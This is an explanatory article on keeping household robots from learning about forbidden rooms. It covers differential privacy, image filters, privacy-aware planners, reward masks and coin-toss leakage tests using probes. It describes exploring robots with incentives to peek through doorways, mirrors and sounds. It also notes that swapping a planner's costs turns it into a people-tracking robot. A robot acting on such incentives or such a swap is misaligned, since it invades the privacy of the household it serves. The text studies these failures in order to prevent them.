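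Better sensors help with a fast panda. If *δ* is 25 m and the tracking limit is 20 m, a sensor that can only divide the interval in two will eventually lose the animal, while one that can divide it into three will not. But Zhang and Shell's figures imply that even a sensor with unlimited divisions could solve at most about 77% of all pairs of limits in which the tracking limit is no larger than *δ*.

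They also prove that some cases are still impossible in two and three dimensions for sensors like O'Kane's. The one-dimensional sensor is an abstraction, since the robot can place its dividing lines anywhere, and they know of no physical sensor that works this way. A real sensor with less freedom would not do better.

A family might face a similar choice with an older man who lives alone. They want the robot to know roughly where he is in case he falls, but always with at least 3 m of uncertainty, so that it can't tell whether he is in bed or at his desk. If he moves no more than 1.5 m in either direction between checks, they may have to accept 6 m of uncertainty. In a small flat, the robot then might not know whether he is in the bedroom or the bathroom. A real flat has walls and doors that the model leaves out, but the family can't assume that careful engineering will satisfy both wishes.

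### What somebody already knows

The poachers know only how fast a panda can move and what the robot has collected. People around a household know much more, and a remark from any of them, combined with data the robot was allowed to collect, could reveal protected information.

The best-known argument about this question concerns databases. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal.

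In her example, a person's exact height is a secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark alone reveals little about her height, but together with the database it gives the exact figure. This is true whether or not Terry Gross is in the database, so she couldn't have protected herself by refusing to take part.

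Such remarks can easily come up in ordinary life. Ken (2015), in the blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea*, imagines an official who mentions that he gave a charity twice as much as its average donor did. If the charity then reports that 200 people gave $10,000 in total, anyone who heard the remark can work out that he gave $100.

Suppose a household robot is allowed to count the plates because it has to load the dishwasher. It hears a child say, "We use four plates when Anna stays over." Neither the remark nor the plate count alone reveals whether Anna is there tonight. But if the robot counts four plates after hearing the remark, it can infer that she is probably asleep in the forbidden bedroom.

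Dwork's proof shows that useful data always leave room for some remark like this. Its main idea works with a single bit. Suppose the dishwasher is full half the time, and this has nothing to do with whether anyone is in the bedroom, which is also true half the time. Someone who knows both facts writes a note:

- "same" if the dishwasher is full and the bedroom occupied, or if neither is true
- "different" if only one of them is true

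Either note by itself leaves the chance that the bedroom is occupied at 50%, and so does looking in the dishwasher. But anyone who has the note and looks in the dishwasher learns whether the bedroom is occupied. Ruling out every such note would mean keeping the robot from learning anything that others couldn't already predict, and then it couldn't do useful work. Dwork and Naor show in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the result holds for useful databases under very general conditions.

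The proof rules out a promise that covers every possible piece of background knowledge. It doesn't show that ordinary remarks usually cause leaks, and nobody is likely to write that note. A household can still ask for no leakage given a stated background *K*, as the earlier test for protected facts does, but that promise may fail once the child mentions the plates.

### Differential privacy

Dwork proposed a more modest promise, called *differential privacy*. Whatever a database publishes should be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data are in it. Let *D* be the data, *D*′ the same data without one person, and *M* the procedure that produces an answer. In the usual definition, for every set of answers *A*,

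*P*(*M*(*D*) in *A*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(*M*(*D*′) in *A*),

and the same must hold with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. The number *ε* sets the strength of the promise. At *ε* = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.11.

This would not have kept Terry Gross's height secret, because the average would be much the same without her. It guarantees only that taking part adds little to her risk. People can accept that when deciding whether to join a survey.

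The usual method is to add random noise to the answer. For a simple count, the noise averages about 1/*ε* in size, which is 10 at *ε* = 0.1. If a manufacturer wants to know how many of 10,000 homes run their robot at night, and the true number is 4,000, an error of 10 hardly matters, but the noise is large enough to hide whether any single home does.

In one home, the same noise would ruin the answer. The number of people in a bedroom is usually 0, 1 or 2, so an error of 10 makes the count useless. The robot could give a randomised yes or no instead. At *ε* = 0.1, this answer would leak only 0.002 bits, but it would be right only 52.5% of the time, which is no help in deciding whether the vacuum will wake someone. At *ε* = 3, it would be right 95% of the time but would leak 0.72 bits. A survey can add noise to each person's answer and still get an accurate average, but the robot needs to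 know about one particular person.

Repeated answers weaken the promise further, because the values of *ε* add up. If the robot answers a question about the same lasting fact on 100 nights, with *ε* = 0.1 each time, the total is 10, and the permitted factor rises from 1.11 to about 22,000.

People who live together also reveal things about each other. If a couple always go to bed at the same time, records of one partner's bedtime reveal the other's, even if the robot records nothing about that second person. Treating the household as one "person" in the definition avoids this problem and suits a manufacturer that pools data from thousands of homes, but it gives the couple no protection from their own robot.

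## Which changes to sensors, planner, reward and memory close which channels?

A couple who want privacy from their own robot have to change the robot. They or its maker can limit what the sensors record, where the planner sends the robot, what the novelty reward applies to and how long the memory keeps things. No single change closes all four channels (the open door, the mirror, the voices and the shoes in the hall), and most of the changes make the robot worse at its work.

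### Sensors

A simple shutter over the camera, when closed, prevents it from recording the bed, the bed's reflection or the shoes by the front door. But the robot also can't find a mug or see a toy in its way. A robot with a laser scanner could keep driving, though the scanner would still measure the shape of anything within range through an open bedroom door, including someone in bed.

Closing the shutter only near the bedroom reduces the time the vacuum drives without its camera. If the shutter closes for the 4 m of corridor around the door, a vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s goes without the camera for about 13 seconds. The camera still records the shoes and the coat in the hall, so this version blocks only the view through the door.

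A switch that cuts the power to the microphones stops them picking up voices, coughs and flushing toilets through closed doors, even if someone has broken into the robot's software. While the microphones are off, the robot can't take voice commands or hear someone calling for help from behind a closed door.

Image filters are a compromise that lets the robot keep seeing. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) compared four of them on robots that a person steers from a distance: a blur that made most text illegible, a drawing of edges only, patches of flat colour called superpixels, and the same patches with false colours. People who rated filtered pictures of things such as a credit card and a pregnancy test were most comfortable with the two superpixel filters.

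Eighteen volunteers then had four minutes to put three objects into a box by steering a two-armed robot. They boxed about as many with the false-colour view as with the clear one. In a second round, Butler and colleagues told them to find out as much as they could about the objects, and the volunteers pushed things around and brought labels up to the camera. This doubled their scores on a quiz about what was there when they had the clear view, but made no significant difference when they had the false-colour view.

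That is encouraging, because an exploring robot also moves around to see more. But the volunteers had only minutes at one table, and a filter that hides the text on a pregnancy test still shows whether someone is in bed.

*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online surveys about what people want from a robot that finds its own way. In the first, 66% of 62 respondents would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces. Respondents preferred a camera that records a coarse image from the start to software that coarsens a sharp one afterwards. For images of a face or an identity card, the resolutions they found acceptable clustered at 32 by 32 pixels or fewer, and those they preferred at 16 by 16 or fewer.

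In the second survey, 149 people viewed images from a real robot's drives towards faces, passports, credit cards and private chats, and chose the resolution at which an image no longer contained private information. The most common choice was 32 by 32 pixels from more than 3 m away and 16 by 16 at about 1 m. At 30 to 45 cm, most chose 16 by 16 or 8 by 8. Huang and colleagues therefore propose lowering the resolution as the robot approaches, since very coarse images also make it harder for the robot to recognise its target. The respondents were 27 years old on average and judged still pictures, so older people living with such a robot may prefer different resolutions.

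A vision-language model was better than the respondents at finding private information in the images. It found none in 50% of the 32-by-32-pixel images taken from more than 3 m away, and none in 20% of those taken from about 1 m.

In the example bedroom, this setting would treat a bed at the back of the room as far away and allow a higher resolution. Even so, in a 90-degree image 32 pixels wide, each pixel would cover 31 cm of the back wall, which is too coarse to show a face. The doorway would be about 13 pixels wide, and a bedside lamp could brighten all of them, so coarse images can hide who is in the room but not whether the light is on. A pair of shoes 1 m from the camera would still cover about five pixels.

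Another approach keeps the image sharp and hides only listed objects. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, built a system that takes a rule such as "never show a person, a laptop or medication". For each new image:

1. A detection model looks for the listed objects and gives a confidence score for each.
2. The system converts the scores into a lower bound on the probability that the detections are right, using labelled images it has already seen.
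3. It blurs or blacks out objects until the guarantee for the whole video so far is above a limit the user has set.

In tests on videos pieced together from photo collections, the system hid 97% of the people on average, and 94% of the listed objects when the rules varied in complexity. On a robot working in a private home, it guaranteed a probability of at least 0.81 that the whole run had obeyed the rule. Checking one image for one kind of object took 159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, or about six images a second. The time grows with the number of kinds of object, so checking for three would reduce the rate to about two images a second.

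The guarantee also shrinks as the video gets longer, because each image multiplies it by a new probability:

*G*ₖ = *G*ₖ₋₁ × *g*ₖ.

If every *g* is 99.9%, the guarantee drops to 37% after 1,000 images, which takes less than three minutes at six images a second. Keeping it at 81% for an hour would require about 99.999% per image. The true success rate may be higher than the guarantee, but the guarantee is too low to reassure a household whose robot films for months.

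Blurring alters the image rather than the map, so it also hides a person reflected in a mirror if the detector recognises the reflection. Anything not on the list of things to blur stays visible, and a blurred person's shape still shows. Choi and colleagues also warn that detectors need better training for small or partly hidden objects. A detector might therefore miss someone asleep under a duvet.

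### Planner

An ordinary planner picks the shortest route and ignores what the camera sees on the way. Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Robots as AI Double Agents*, change the cost of a route so that exposure counts. They cut the route *π* into short pieces Δ*π* and add up their costs:

*c*(*π*) = Σ cost(Δ*π*),

where cost(Δ*π*) is *w*‖Δ*π*‖ if the camera sees a private region from that piece, and ‖Δ*π*‖/*w* if it doesn't. The bars denote length, and the weight *w* is greater than 1.

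An exposed metre therefore costs *w*² times as much as a hidden one. With *w* = 2, 4 m of corridor in view of the bedroom costs 8 and a hidden 12 m detour through the living room costs 6, so the robot takes the detour. It would accept a hidden detour of up to 16 m. If the corridor is the only way to the kitchen, the robot still drives past the bedroom, because the cost is finite.

Shome and colleagues tested this in simulation with one, three and nine people, treating a sphere around each person's head as private. The camera was on the robot's wrist or its movable head. In the scene with three people, a planner that ignored privacy had someone's head in view for about a quarter of the motion. When the planner penalized exposure, it fell below 0.25% in every scene, and the researchers describe the paths as still relatively short.

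Swapping the two costs makes the same planner try to keep people in view. With a weight of 2 after the swap, the camera had someone in view for more than 58% of the motion on average, and the paths were less than 1.4 times the ordinary length. A household would probably not notice such a detour. Anyone who can edit the cost function can make this change, and the tools are in open-source planning software.

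An exploring robot may also look into the bedroom despite a penalty. If looking adds 38 points of novelty reward and each exposed step subtracts 10, a look that takes one step still gains the robot 28 points. The planner needs a ban on exposed steps, or a penalty larger than the highest possible novelty reward.

*PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024) uses a vision-language model to choose the most private route. The software draws each possible route on a floor plan and gives the model an instruction, such as delivering a classified file to the HR office. It runs the model five times and takes the route chosen most often. The aim is mainly to keep people from seeing what the robot carries.

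In tests on plans of three office areas, the chosen routes were 47%, 62% and 51% longer than the shortest routes. Their risk scores were 50% and 53% lower in the first two areas. In the third, the score was 35% lower according to the results table but about a quarter lower according to the text.

Those scores can't show whether a household would gain any privacy. Yu and colleagues compute risk from distances on the map, and the risk is highest in open areas far from offices and conference rooms. A robot parked at an office door would get a low score even if its camera had a direct view inside.

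The strictest planner would forbid every position from which the camera could see any of the bedroom. If the bedroom door is open, the wall is 10 cm thick and the robot is 1 m from it, the door frame completely blocks the view only from points more than 8 m beyond the edge of the door. The ban would therefore cover about 17 m of corridor, which is the whole corridor in most homes. If the kitchen is at the other end, the robot can't get there until someone shuts the bedroom door.

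The robot can still use the corridor if a rule limits where its camera points. With a 90-degree camera that can turn, a robot 4 m before the middle of the door has to point the camera 32 degrees towards the opposite wall to keep the doorway out of the picture. At 2 m the angle is 22 degrees, and from 60 cm before the middle of the door onwards, the camera can face straight ahead. The robot then sees none of the bedroom directly, compared with 15% of the floor if the camera always faces forwards.

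While the camera is turned, the robot sees little of the floor on the bedroom side and needs another sensor to avoid a toy there. A vacuum with a fixed camera would have to turn its whole body. Blacking out the part of the image that contains the doorway makes more sense for a robot with fisheye lenses.

The rule also hides a mirror inside the bedroom, because the robot could see it only through the door. If a mirror hangs on the opposite wall of the corridor, the rule makes things worse, because the robot turns its camera away from the bedroom and towards the bedroom's reflection. The rule doesn't close the channels of sound or the shoes in the hall, since neither depends on where the camera points.

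### Reward

A robot's maker can exclude the no-go zone from the novelty reward. If the robot earns points for newly mapped floor, the software stops counting cells inside the zone. The look from the threshold then earns 0 points instead of 38, so the robot has no reason to make the trip. The household loses little, because the robot doesn't need to know its way around a room it may not enter.

When the reward is based on images, the software has to black out the bedroom before computing the reward. Random Network Distillation, for example, turns the whole image into one summary, and the software can't remove the bedroom from that summary afterwards. To find the pixels that show the bedroom, the software uses the depth camera to place each pixel on the map and checks whether it falls inside the forbidden zone.

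A reward mask defined by map coordinates misses anything the robot maps to the wrong place or doesn't map at all. For example, a laundry basket seen in the bedroom mirror appears on the map behind the back wall, outside the forbidden zone, so the robot is still rewarded for seeing it. Because the mask removes the reward for the direct view, the reflection may be the most rewarding thing left to look at.

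Voices do not appear on the map. The microphone picks them up in the corridor, and a reward for unfamiliar combinations of sight and sound would encourage the robot to stand there. The shoes are mapped correctly, but their location is in the hall. A robot rewarded for learning progress is rewarded for getting better at predicting when the shoes will appear, which also teaches it the household's evening routine.

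Removing the novelty reward altogether would stop the robot from seeking information about forbidden rooms, but the robot might also stop exploring in useful ways, such as checking for moved furniture. It could also still learn about those rooms incidentally. On its way to fetch a glass, it would still pass an open door with its camera on. If its software trains a prediction model on everything the camera records, the model can learn the occupant's bedtime without a reward for it.

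*Causal influence diagrams* help to find such leftover incentives before anyone builds the robot. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a system as boxes joined by arrows. One box is the agent's decision, one or more are its reward, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that fact before choosing. A small diagram of the home needs five arrows:

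- the woman comes home → shoes in the hall
- the woman comes home → someone in the bedroom
- shoes in the hall → robot's choice
- robot's choice → reward
- someone in the bedroom → reward

Suppose the robot must choose between waiting at the bedroom door and exploring the kitchen. Waiting earns 10 points if someone is in the bedroom and 0 if not, exploring the kitchen always earns 4, and the bedroom is occupied half the time. If the robot can't tell whether anyone is in the bedroom, it should wait at the door, for an average of 5 points. If it could tell, it would wait only when the bedroom was occupied and otherwise explore the kitchen, for an average of 7. The 2-point difference is the *value of information*, the most the robot could gain on average by learning whether the bedroom is occupied before it chooses.

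Checking her shoes is useful for the same reason. Given the earlier figures for how often they are by the door, a robot that checks them first averages 6.3 points, 1.3 more than one that doesn't, even though the reward has no term for shoes.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone can show whether such a gain is possible. For a fact *X* that the decision *D* doesn't affect, add an arrow from *X* to *D*. Observing *X* can't help if

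*X* ⊥ *U* | *D*, other observations,

where *U* is the part of the reward that the decision affects. The formula means that once one knows the robot's choice and everything else it observes, no open path in the diagram connects *X* to the reward. If an open path remains, some set of numbers that fits the diagram makes *X* worth observing.

A complete mask removes the last arrow in the list. The only remaining path from the bedroom to the reward runs through the shoes and the robot's choice, which the test holds fixed, so knowing who is in the bedroom has no value. Going to the door earns nothing under this mask, and the shoes lose their value too. If the mask covers only the camera, and unfamiliar voices at the door still earn 6 points, the arrow stays and knowing who is in the bedroom is still worth 1 point.

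Even without a novelty reward, a chore can restore the robot's incentive to learn about a forbidden room. Suppose the robot earns 4 points for vacuuming the corridor but loses 10 if it wakes someone in the bedroom, which is empty half the time. If it can't tell when the bedroom is empty, it should wait, for 0 points, but with that information it could vacuum only at those times and average 2. Asking the robot not to wake anyone therefore gives it a reason to find out who is asleep.

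A robot that passes the test can also still reveal information through its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts university applicants' grades from their high schools. In their example, knowing an applicant's race would add nothing, but the predictions still depend on race because race affects which school people attend. A robot that clears away dirty bowls may likewise gain nothing from knowing whether the woman is at home, but anyone who follows its trips to the kitchen could still tell which evenings she ate there.

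The diagrams also can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and they depend on the designer knowing which arrows to draw. If the designer forgets the mirror, the diagram will leave out that channel and make the robot look safer than it is.

A related method deals with robots that change the room to make it more interesting. An exploring robot might learn that bumping the bedroom door makes someone get up, which earns a fresh reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this kind of incentive. They score each action as if the sensitive part of the world had stayed as it would have been under some default action:

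score(*a*) = reward(*a*, *B* under the default action).

In the home, *B* would be the state of the bedroom, and the default might be to stay on the charger. Bumping the door then doesn't raise the score, because the score is calculated as if the sleeper had stayed asleep.

In one of their simulations, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent also takes the short path. By the same logic, a robot trained this way would not push the bedroom door open but might still look in if someone else had left it open. To remove the incentive to look in, the designer also has to delete the arrow from the bedroom to the reward.

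Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an incentive is safe only if the agent's side effects are unlikely to do harm. In their simulation of software that recommends articles, their method slowed the change in users' tastes, but tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, a robot with no incentive to learn about a bedroom can still learn about it by seeing it on ordinary errands. Their method also needs an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide one, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

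### Memory

Information that gets past the sensor limits can do less harm if the robot soon forgets it. Forgetting helps most with lasting facts. In the earlier example of a couple who may sleep in separate rooms, weak clues from 100 nights gave the right answer about 89% of the time, compared with 63% if the robot keeps only the last seven nights.

Deleting old photographs removes what the robot has learned about a forbidden room only if the robot also deletes the conclusions it drew from them. A running count of how many of the 100 nightly clues suggested separate rooms takes seven bits to store and is as informative on that question as the clues themselves. A retention limit therefore has to cover counts, averages and labels as well as images.

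Keeping data only briefly does not protect facts about the present moment. A robot that sees someone in bed and tells the owner a second later has leaked the fact, even if it deletes the image that night. Deleting a video from the robot also does not remove copies on the owner's phone or the maker's server. Butler and colleagues suggest that autonomous robots store their data in filtered form, which would also limit the damage from copies.

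The household could also let the robot keep each day's records but not link them across days. The software would store each day separately, without names or dates, and never compare them. This is hard to guarantee, because the same red shoes in two days' records are enough to link them. Xu and Ayday's attackers also matched altered descriptions to the right scenes without needing names.

Both limits prevent the robot from giving help that depends on the household's routine. A robot that forgets everything overnight can't put out the cereal before breakfast, or notice that an older man hasn't made his coffee at the usual time. The maker could let it keep the walls and furniture on its map so it doesn't have to relearn the layout every morning.

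Erasing an exploring robot's memory can send it back to the bedroom. If the software erases the mapped cells every night, looking in from the threshold earns 38 points again the next morning. A reward based on visit counts has the same problem, since the first visit after each reset earns the full reward. A household that wants the robot to keep data only briefly therefore needs the reward mask too.

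Trained models are the hardest part of the memory to clean. Training on a month of evening videos changes millions of numbers inside a network, and no single number stores the bedtime. Deleting the videos doesn't change those numbers, so the robot can still predict that someone will go to bed at 22:40.

Retraining from scratch without the data is the sure way to remove its influence. A maker can reduce the computation this takes by training ten smaller models, each on data from different days, and averaging their predictions. Removing one day's data then requires retraining only one model. The smaller models may predict less well, because each learns from less data. Quicker methods adjust the existing network until it behaves like one trained without the data, but it may still contain traces that a different test would reveal.

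Even perfect retraining removes only what the deleted data contributed. If the maker deletes every image of the bedroom and retrains on the hall, the kitchen and the bathroom, the new model can learn the bedtime again from the shoes and the toothpaste. To prevent that, the maker would have to delete those records too, which would remove much of what makes the robot useful.

The table assumes a robot that can sense at a distance only with a camera and a microphone. The mirror is inside the bedroom, and "traces" are visible clues such as the shoes and the bowl.

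| Remedy | Doorway | Mirror | Sound | Traces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shutter, closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | No vision |
| Microphone switch, off | Open | Open | Closed | Open | No voice commands or calls for help |
| Low-resolution images | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Reduced | Poorer object recognition |
| Blurring listed objects | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Reduced if listed | Fewer images per second |
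| Penalty on exposed routes | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Longer routes |
| Ban on positions with a view in | Closed | Closed | Reduced by distance | Open | May close the corridor |
| Rule on camera direction | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Poor view of one side |
| Reward mask on the map | No seeking, but still open | Open | Open | Open | Little |
| Short retention | Less build-up | Less build-up | Less build-up | Less build-up | No learned routines |

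## How can one test whether a robot has learned about a forbidden room?

A log of a robot's positions can show that the robot stayed out of the bedroom, but not what it learned about the room. Suppose two robots each spend a minute 1 m outside the open door, one with its camera pointed at the bed and the other at the hall wall opposite the door. Their position logs are identical, but only the first robot has seen 60% of the bedroom floor. Logging the camera's direction would distinguish the two robots, but it wouldn't show whether a robot had heard a voice from the bedroom or learned what the shoes in the hall indicate about the room.

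A tester therefore has to examine what the robot stored. Looking through the files is unreliable, as the blank-wall videos showed. A better test is to put a known fact in the room and check whether a program can recover it from the robot's data.

### A test with a coin

Suppose the protected fact is which of two machines, a fan or a dehumidifier, is running in the bedroom. The test then goes as follows:

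1. Toss a coin before each trial to choose the machine, put it in the bedroom and switch it on.
2. Reset the robot to the same starting state.
3. Let it explore for an hour with the bedroom as a no-go zone.
4. Copy everything it stored or sent, including images, sound, maps, counts and the numbers inside its neural networks.
5. After many trials, use some of them to train a predictor, a program that guesses the machine from the copied data.
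6. Score the predictor on trials it has not seen.

The tester has to hide the machine that isn't placed in the bedroom. If the dehumidifier is standing in the kitchen, the robot's data reveal by elimination that the fan is in the bedroom. The robot should also be off while the tester carries the chosen machine into the bedroom.

The fourth step covers more than the robot's photographs because a household robot's learned models may leak information through their parameters, memories or outputs, as the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns.

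Security researchers test other systems in much the same way. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, run a system on randomly chosen secrets and train a classifier to guess each secret *s* from the output *o*. Its error rate is an estimate of the lowest error that any attacker could achieve,

*R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ *P*(*s*) *P*(*o* | *s*).

The best attacker guesses the most probable secret for each output. Summing the probability of a correct guess over all outputs, weighted by how often each output occurs, gives the attacker's overall success rate. An older method estimates the probabilities by counting how often each output occurs with each secret. This would fail for a robot's camera images because they almost never repeat.

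Cherubin and colleagues instead use predictors such as nearest neighbour, which guesses the secret that went with the most similar earlier output. In one artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, nearest neighbour needed 333 examples, while counting needed 35,016. In another, designed to make nearest neighbour perform badly, it needed more examples than counting. Since no method is best for every system, they recommend trying several.

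### Why the coin matters

If the tester asked whether the bedroom contained a bed, a predictor could be right nearly every time without any data from the robot. General knowledge of homes doesn't help if the tester sets the fact in question by coin toss. Xu and Ayday also scored their attacks on unseen scenes, but facts such as the room type came with the simulated scenes and weren't set by coin toss.

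Research on language models shows what can go wrong without randomisation. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined eight datasets for evaluating such attacks. On all eight, simple programs that never looked at the model did better than the best attacks.

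Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) discuss one cause in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. The comparison texts often date from after the model's training, so a program can tell the two groups apart by the dates and events they mention. A robot test would have the same fault if the tester ran all the fan trials in July and all the dehumidifier trials in November, because the predictor could tell them apart by the daylight in the hall. To check for such faults, the tester can train a second predictor on only the date, trial number and battery level. If there is no such fault, the second predictor should be right about half the time.

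Zhang and colleagues also describe a test that works with a single run. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later rank all possible numbers by how well a model predicts them. If the model never received the real number, the chance that it ranks in the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k*/*N*.

The tester could pick one of 1,000 pictures at random and hang it in the bedroom. If the robot uses Random Network Distillation, a low error means a picture is familiar, so the tester can rank all 1,000 pictures by error after the run. If the robot had learned nothing about the picture in the bedroom, the chance of that picture having the lowest error would be at most 1 in 1,000. This test suits a home where nobody can reset the robot hundreds of times. It can show that information about the picture reached the robot, but not how much the robot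 learned about anything else.

### How many trials?

The coin toss gives the fact an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the leakage is at least

1 − *H*(*a*).

At 75% accuracy, that is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. The true figure may be higher, because a better predictor might extract more information from the same data.

The number of scored trials needed to distinguish an accuracy *a* from guessing is roughly

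*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*))) / (*a* − 0.5))².

This gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Accuracy | Leakage, at least | Scored trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits | about 780 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | about 194 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | about 30 |

At an hour each, 194 trials take eight days without a break, and the trials for training the predictor come on top.

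A score slightly above 50% may be luck. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, reports that accuracy over 200 two-way trials must exceed 56% to be significant at the 5% level and 61% at the 0.1% level.

A score of exactly 50% doesn't prove that nothing leaked. If the predictor is right in 50 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 40% to 60%. A majority vote over 100 independent clues is right about 98% of the time, even if each clue is only 60% accurate.

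### Reading the robot's internal state

A robot may store a fact in the numbers inside a neural network, where nobody can look it up. Researchers read such facts with a *probe*, a small predictor that takes those numbers as its input. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the simplest kind, a linear probe, for networks that control robots. The researcher feeds recorded observations into the network, copies the numbers *z* that it computes at an intermediate layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

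*w* · *z* + *b*

predicts the fact. The network itself doesn't change.

Probes can find a map in a robot that has no mapping software. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point in 3D copies of real houses. The robots could sense only their own movement, but they reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never been in. A linear probe of their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision, compared with 50% for guessing.

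Wijmans and colleagues then trained another network to draw the floor plan from the robot's memory. The drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network taken along the same path. They often included places the robot had not visited. If the robot had followed one wall, for example, the drawing might show a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor.

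Wijmans and colleagues point out that part of that success came from general knowledge of how houses look. The coin toss would remove this part from a test of the bedroom. Wijmans and colleagues also found no convincing evidence of such maps in robots with a depth camera, so the result may not carry over to a typical home robot.

Their robots tended to forget detours, so a copy of the memory made at the end of a run could miss something the robot had stored at the bedroom door. The tester should therefore copy the memory during the run as well. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear probes could recover where a simulated foraging agent had been up to 50 to 100 steps earlier, which gives a rough idea of how often to copy the memory.

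The choice of probe also matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), linear probes reconstructed an agent's map with only 39.1% accuracy, and more flexible probes did better. But a flexible probe can learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checked for this by giving words arbitrary labels. One probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it scored 92.8% on the arbitrary labels. A linear probe identified parts of speech almost as well, at 97.2%, but scored 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. Memorising answers doesn't help in the coin test, because each unseen trial has its own coin toss.

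*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows that a probe can recover information that a network doesn't need for its task. This is a serious weakness of probing for researchers who want to explain a network's behaviour. It matters less for privacy, since anyone who gets hold of the network could recover the information whether or not the robot uses it.

### Closing one channel at a time

If the test finds a leak, the tester can repeat it with the mirror covered, the microphones off or the door shut. The accuracies in this table are invented.

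| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything open | 95% |
| Mirror covered | 95% |
| Microphones off | 95% |
| Door shut | 70% |
| Door shut, microphones off | 50% |

Closing one channel at a time can miss a channel that duplicates another. While the door is open, switching off the microphones seems to make no difference, because the camera can still see whether the machine is a fan or a dehumidifier. The tester has to shut the door to discover that the robot can also tell the two apart by their hum. The tester should therefore also close all the channels and reopen them one by one.

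Shutting the door also blocks the reflection in the mirror, so the mirror has to be tested separately. The tester could leave the door open and put the machine beside the door frame, where the robot can see it only in the mirror. If covering the mirror then lowers the accuracy, the reflection was giving the robot information about the machine.

If the predictor is still more accurate than guessing with the door shut, the mirror covered and the microphones off, the robot has an overlooked channel or the tester has made a mistake. For example, the fan might shake the floor, or its box might be in the hall.

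Three channels that can each be open or closed make eight combinations, so testing them all at 194 scored trials each takes 1,552 trials. Comparing two combinations takes more trials of each, about 356 to distinguish 70% from 60%.

### Did the robot go looking?

A robot can learn about the forbidden bedroom by seeking information or by passing the door on an errand. To tell these apart, the tester can compare the exploring robot with an identical one that follows fixed routes. For a fair comparison, the tester can record the exploring robot's paths while the bedroom door is shut, then have the second robot repeat them with the door open. Both robots then spend the same time in the home, but the view through the door has not influenced the second robot's path.

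Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time with data from the fixed routes and 95% with data from the exploring robot. The 80% shows how much the data from ordinary trips reveals about the bedroom, and the increase comes from the robot's choice of movements. The robot may still have gone to the threshold because it was a good place to map the corridor, rather than to see into the bedroom.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for what an agent's behaviour is meant to achieve. The tester guarantees the outcome the agent is suspected of seeking, then checks whether the agent still does the same thing. In the paper's example, a program playing a video game had always found a coin at the far end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not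 enough to explain its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

For a robot rewarded for newly mapped floor, the tester could add the 38 cells visible from the threshold to its map before the run. If the robot then stops going to the threshold, it was probably going there to map those cells. If it keeps going, it has some other reason. Ward and colleagues caution that their test could attribute intentions to almost any system that adapts, so a changed route is better evidence of intent in a robot that reliably maximises its reward.

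### Simulated homes first

If the predictor fails, a better one might still succeed. Xu and Ayday say that someone might be able to infer more than their measured attacks did, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result from a linear probe as weak evidence that the information is absent.

If a coin toss decides whether there is a fan in the bedroom, the test would also miss clues that come from routines, such as shoes left in the hall, because the fan doesn't affect whether people take off their shoes. The tester could ask a volunteer to go to bed or go out depending on the coin, but random bedtimes would destroy the routine that a robot might learn. Testing what a robot learns from real habits takes weeks in homes where everyone has consented.

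According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), the CASAS project has published long-term data from motion and other sensors in homes, which are useful for testing routine detection. The data can't replace the coin test, because the residents' habits were not random and they include little video or audio, for privacy reasons.

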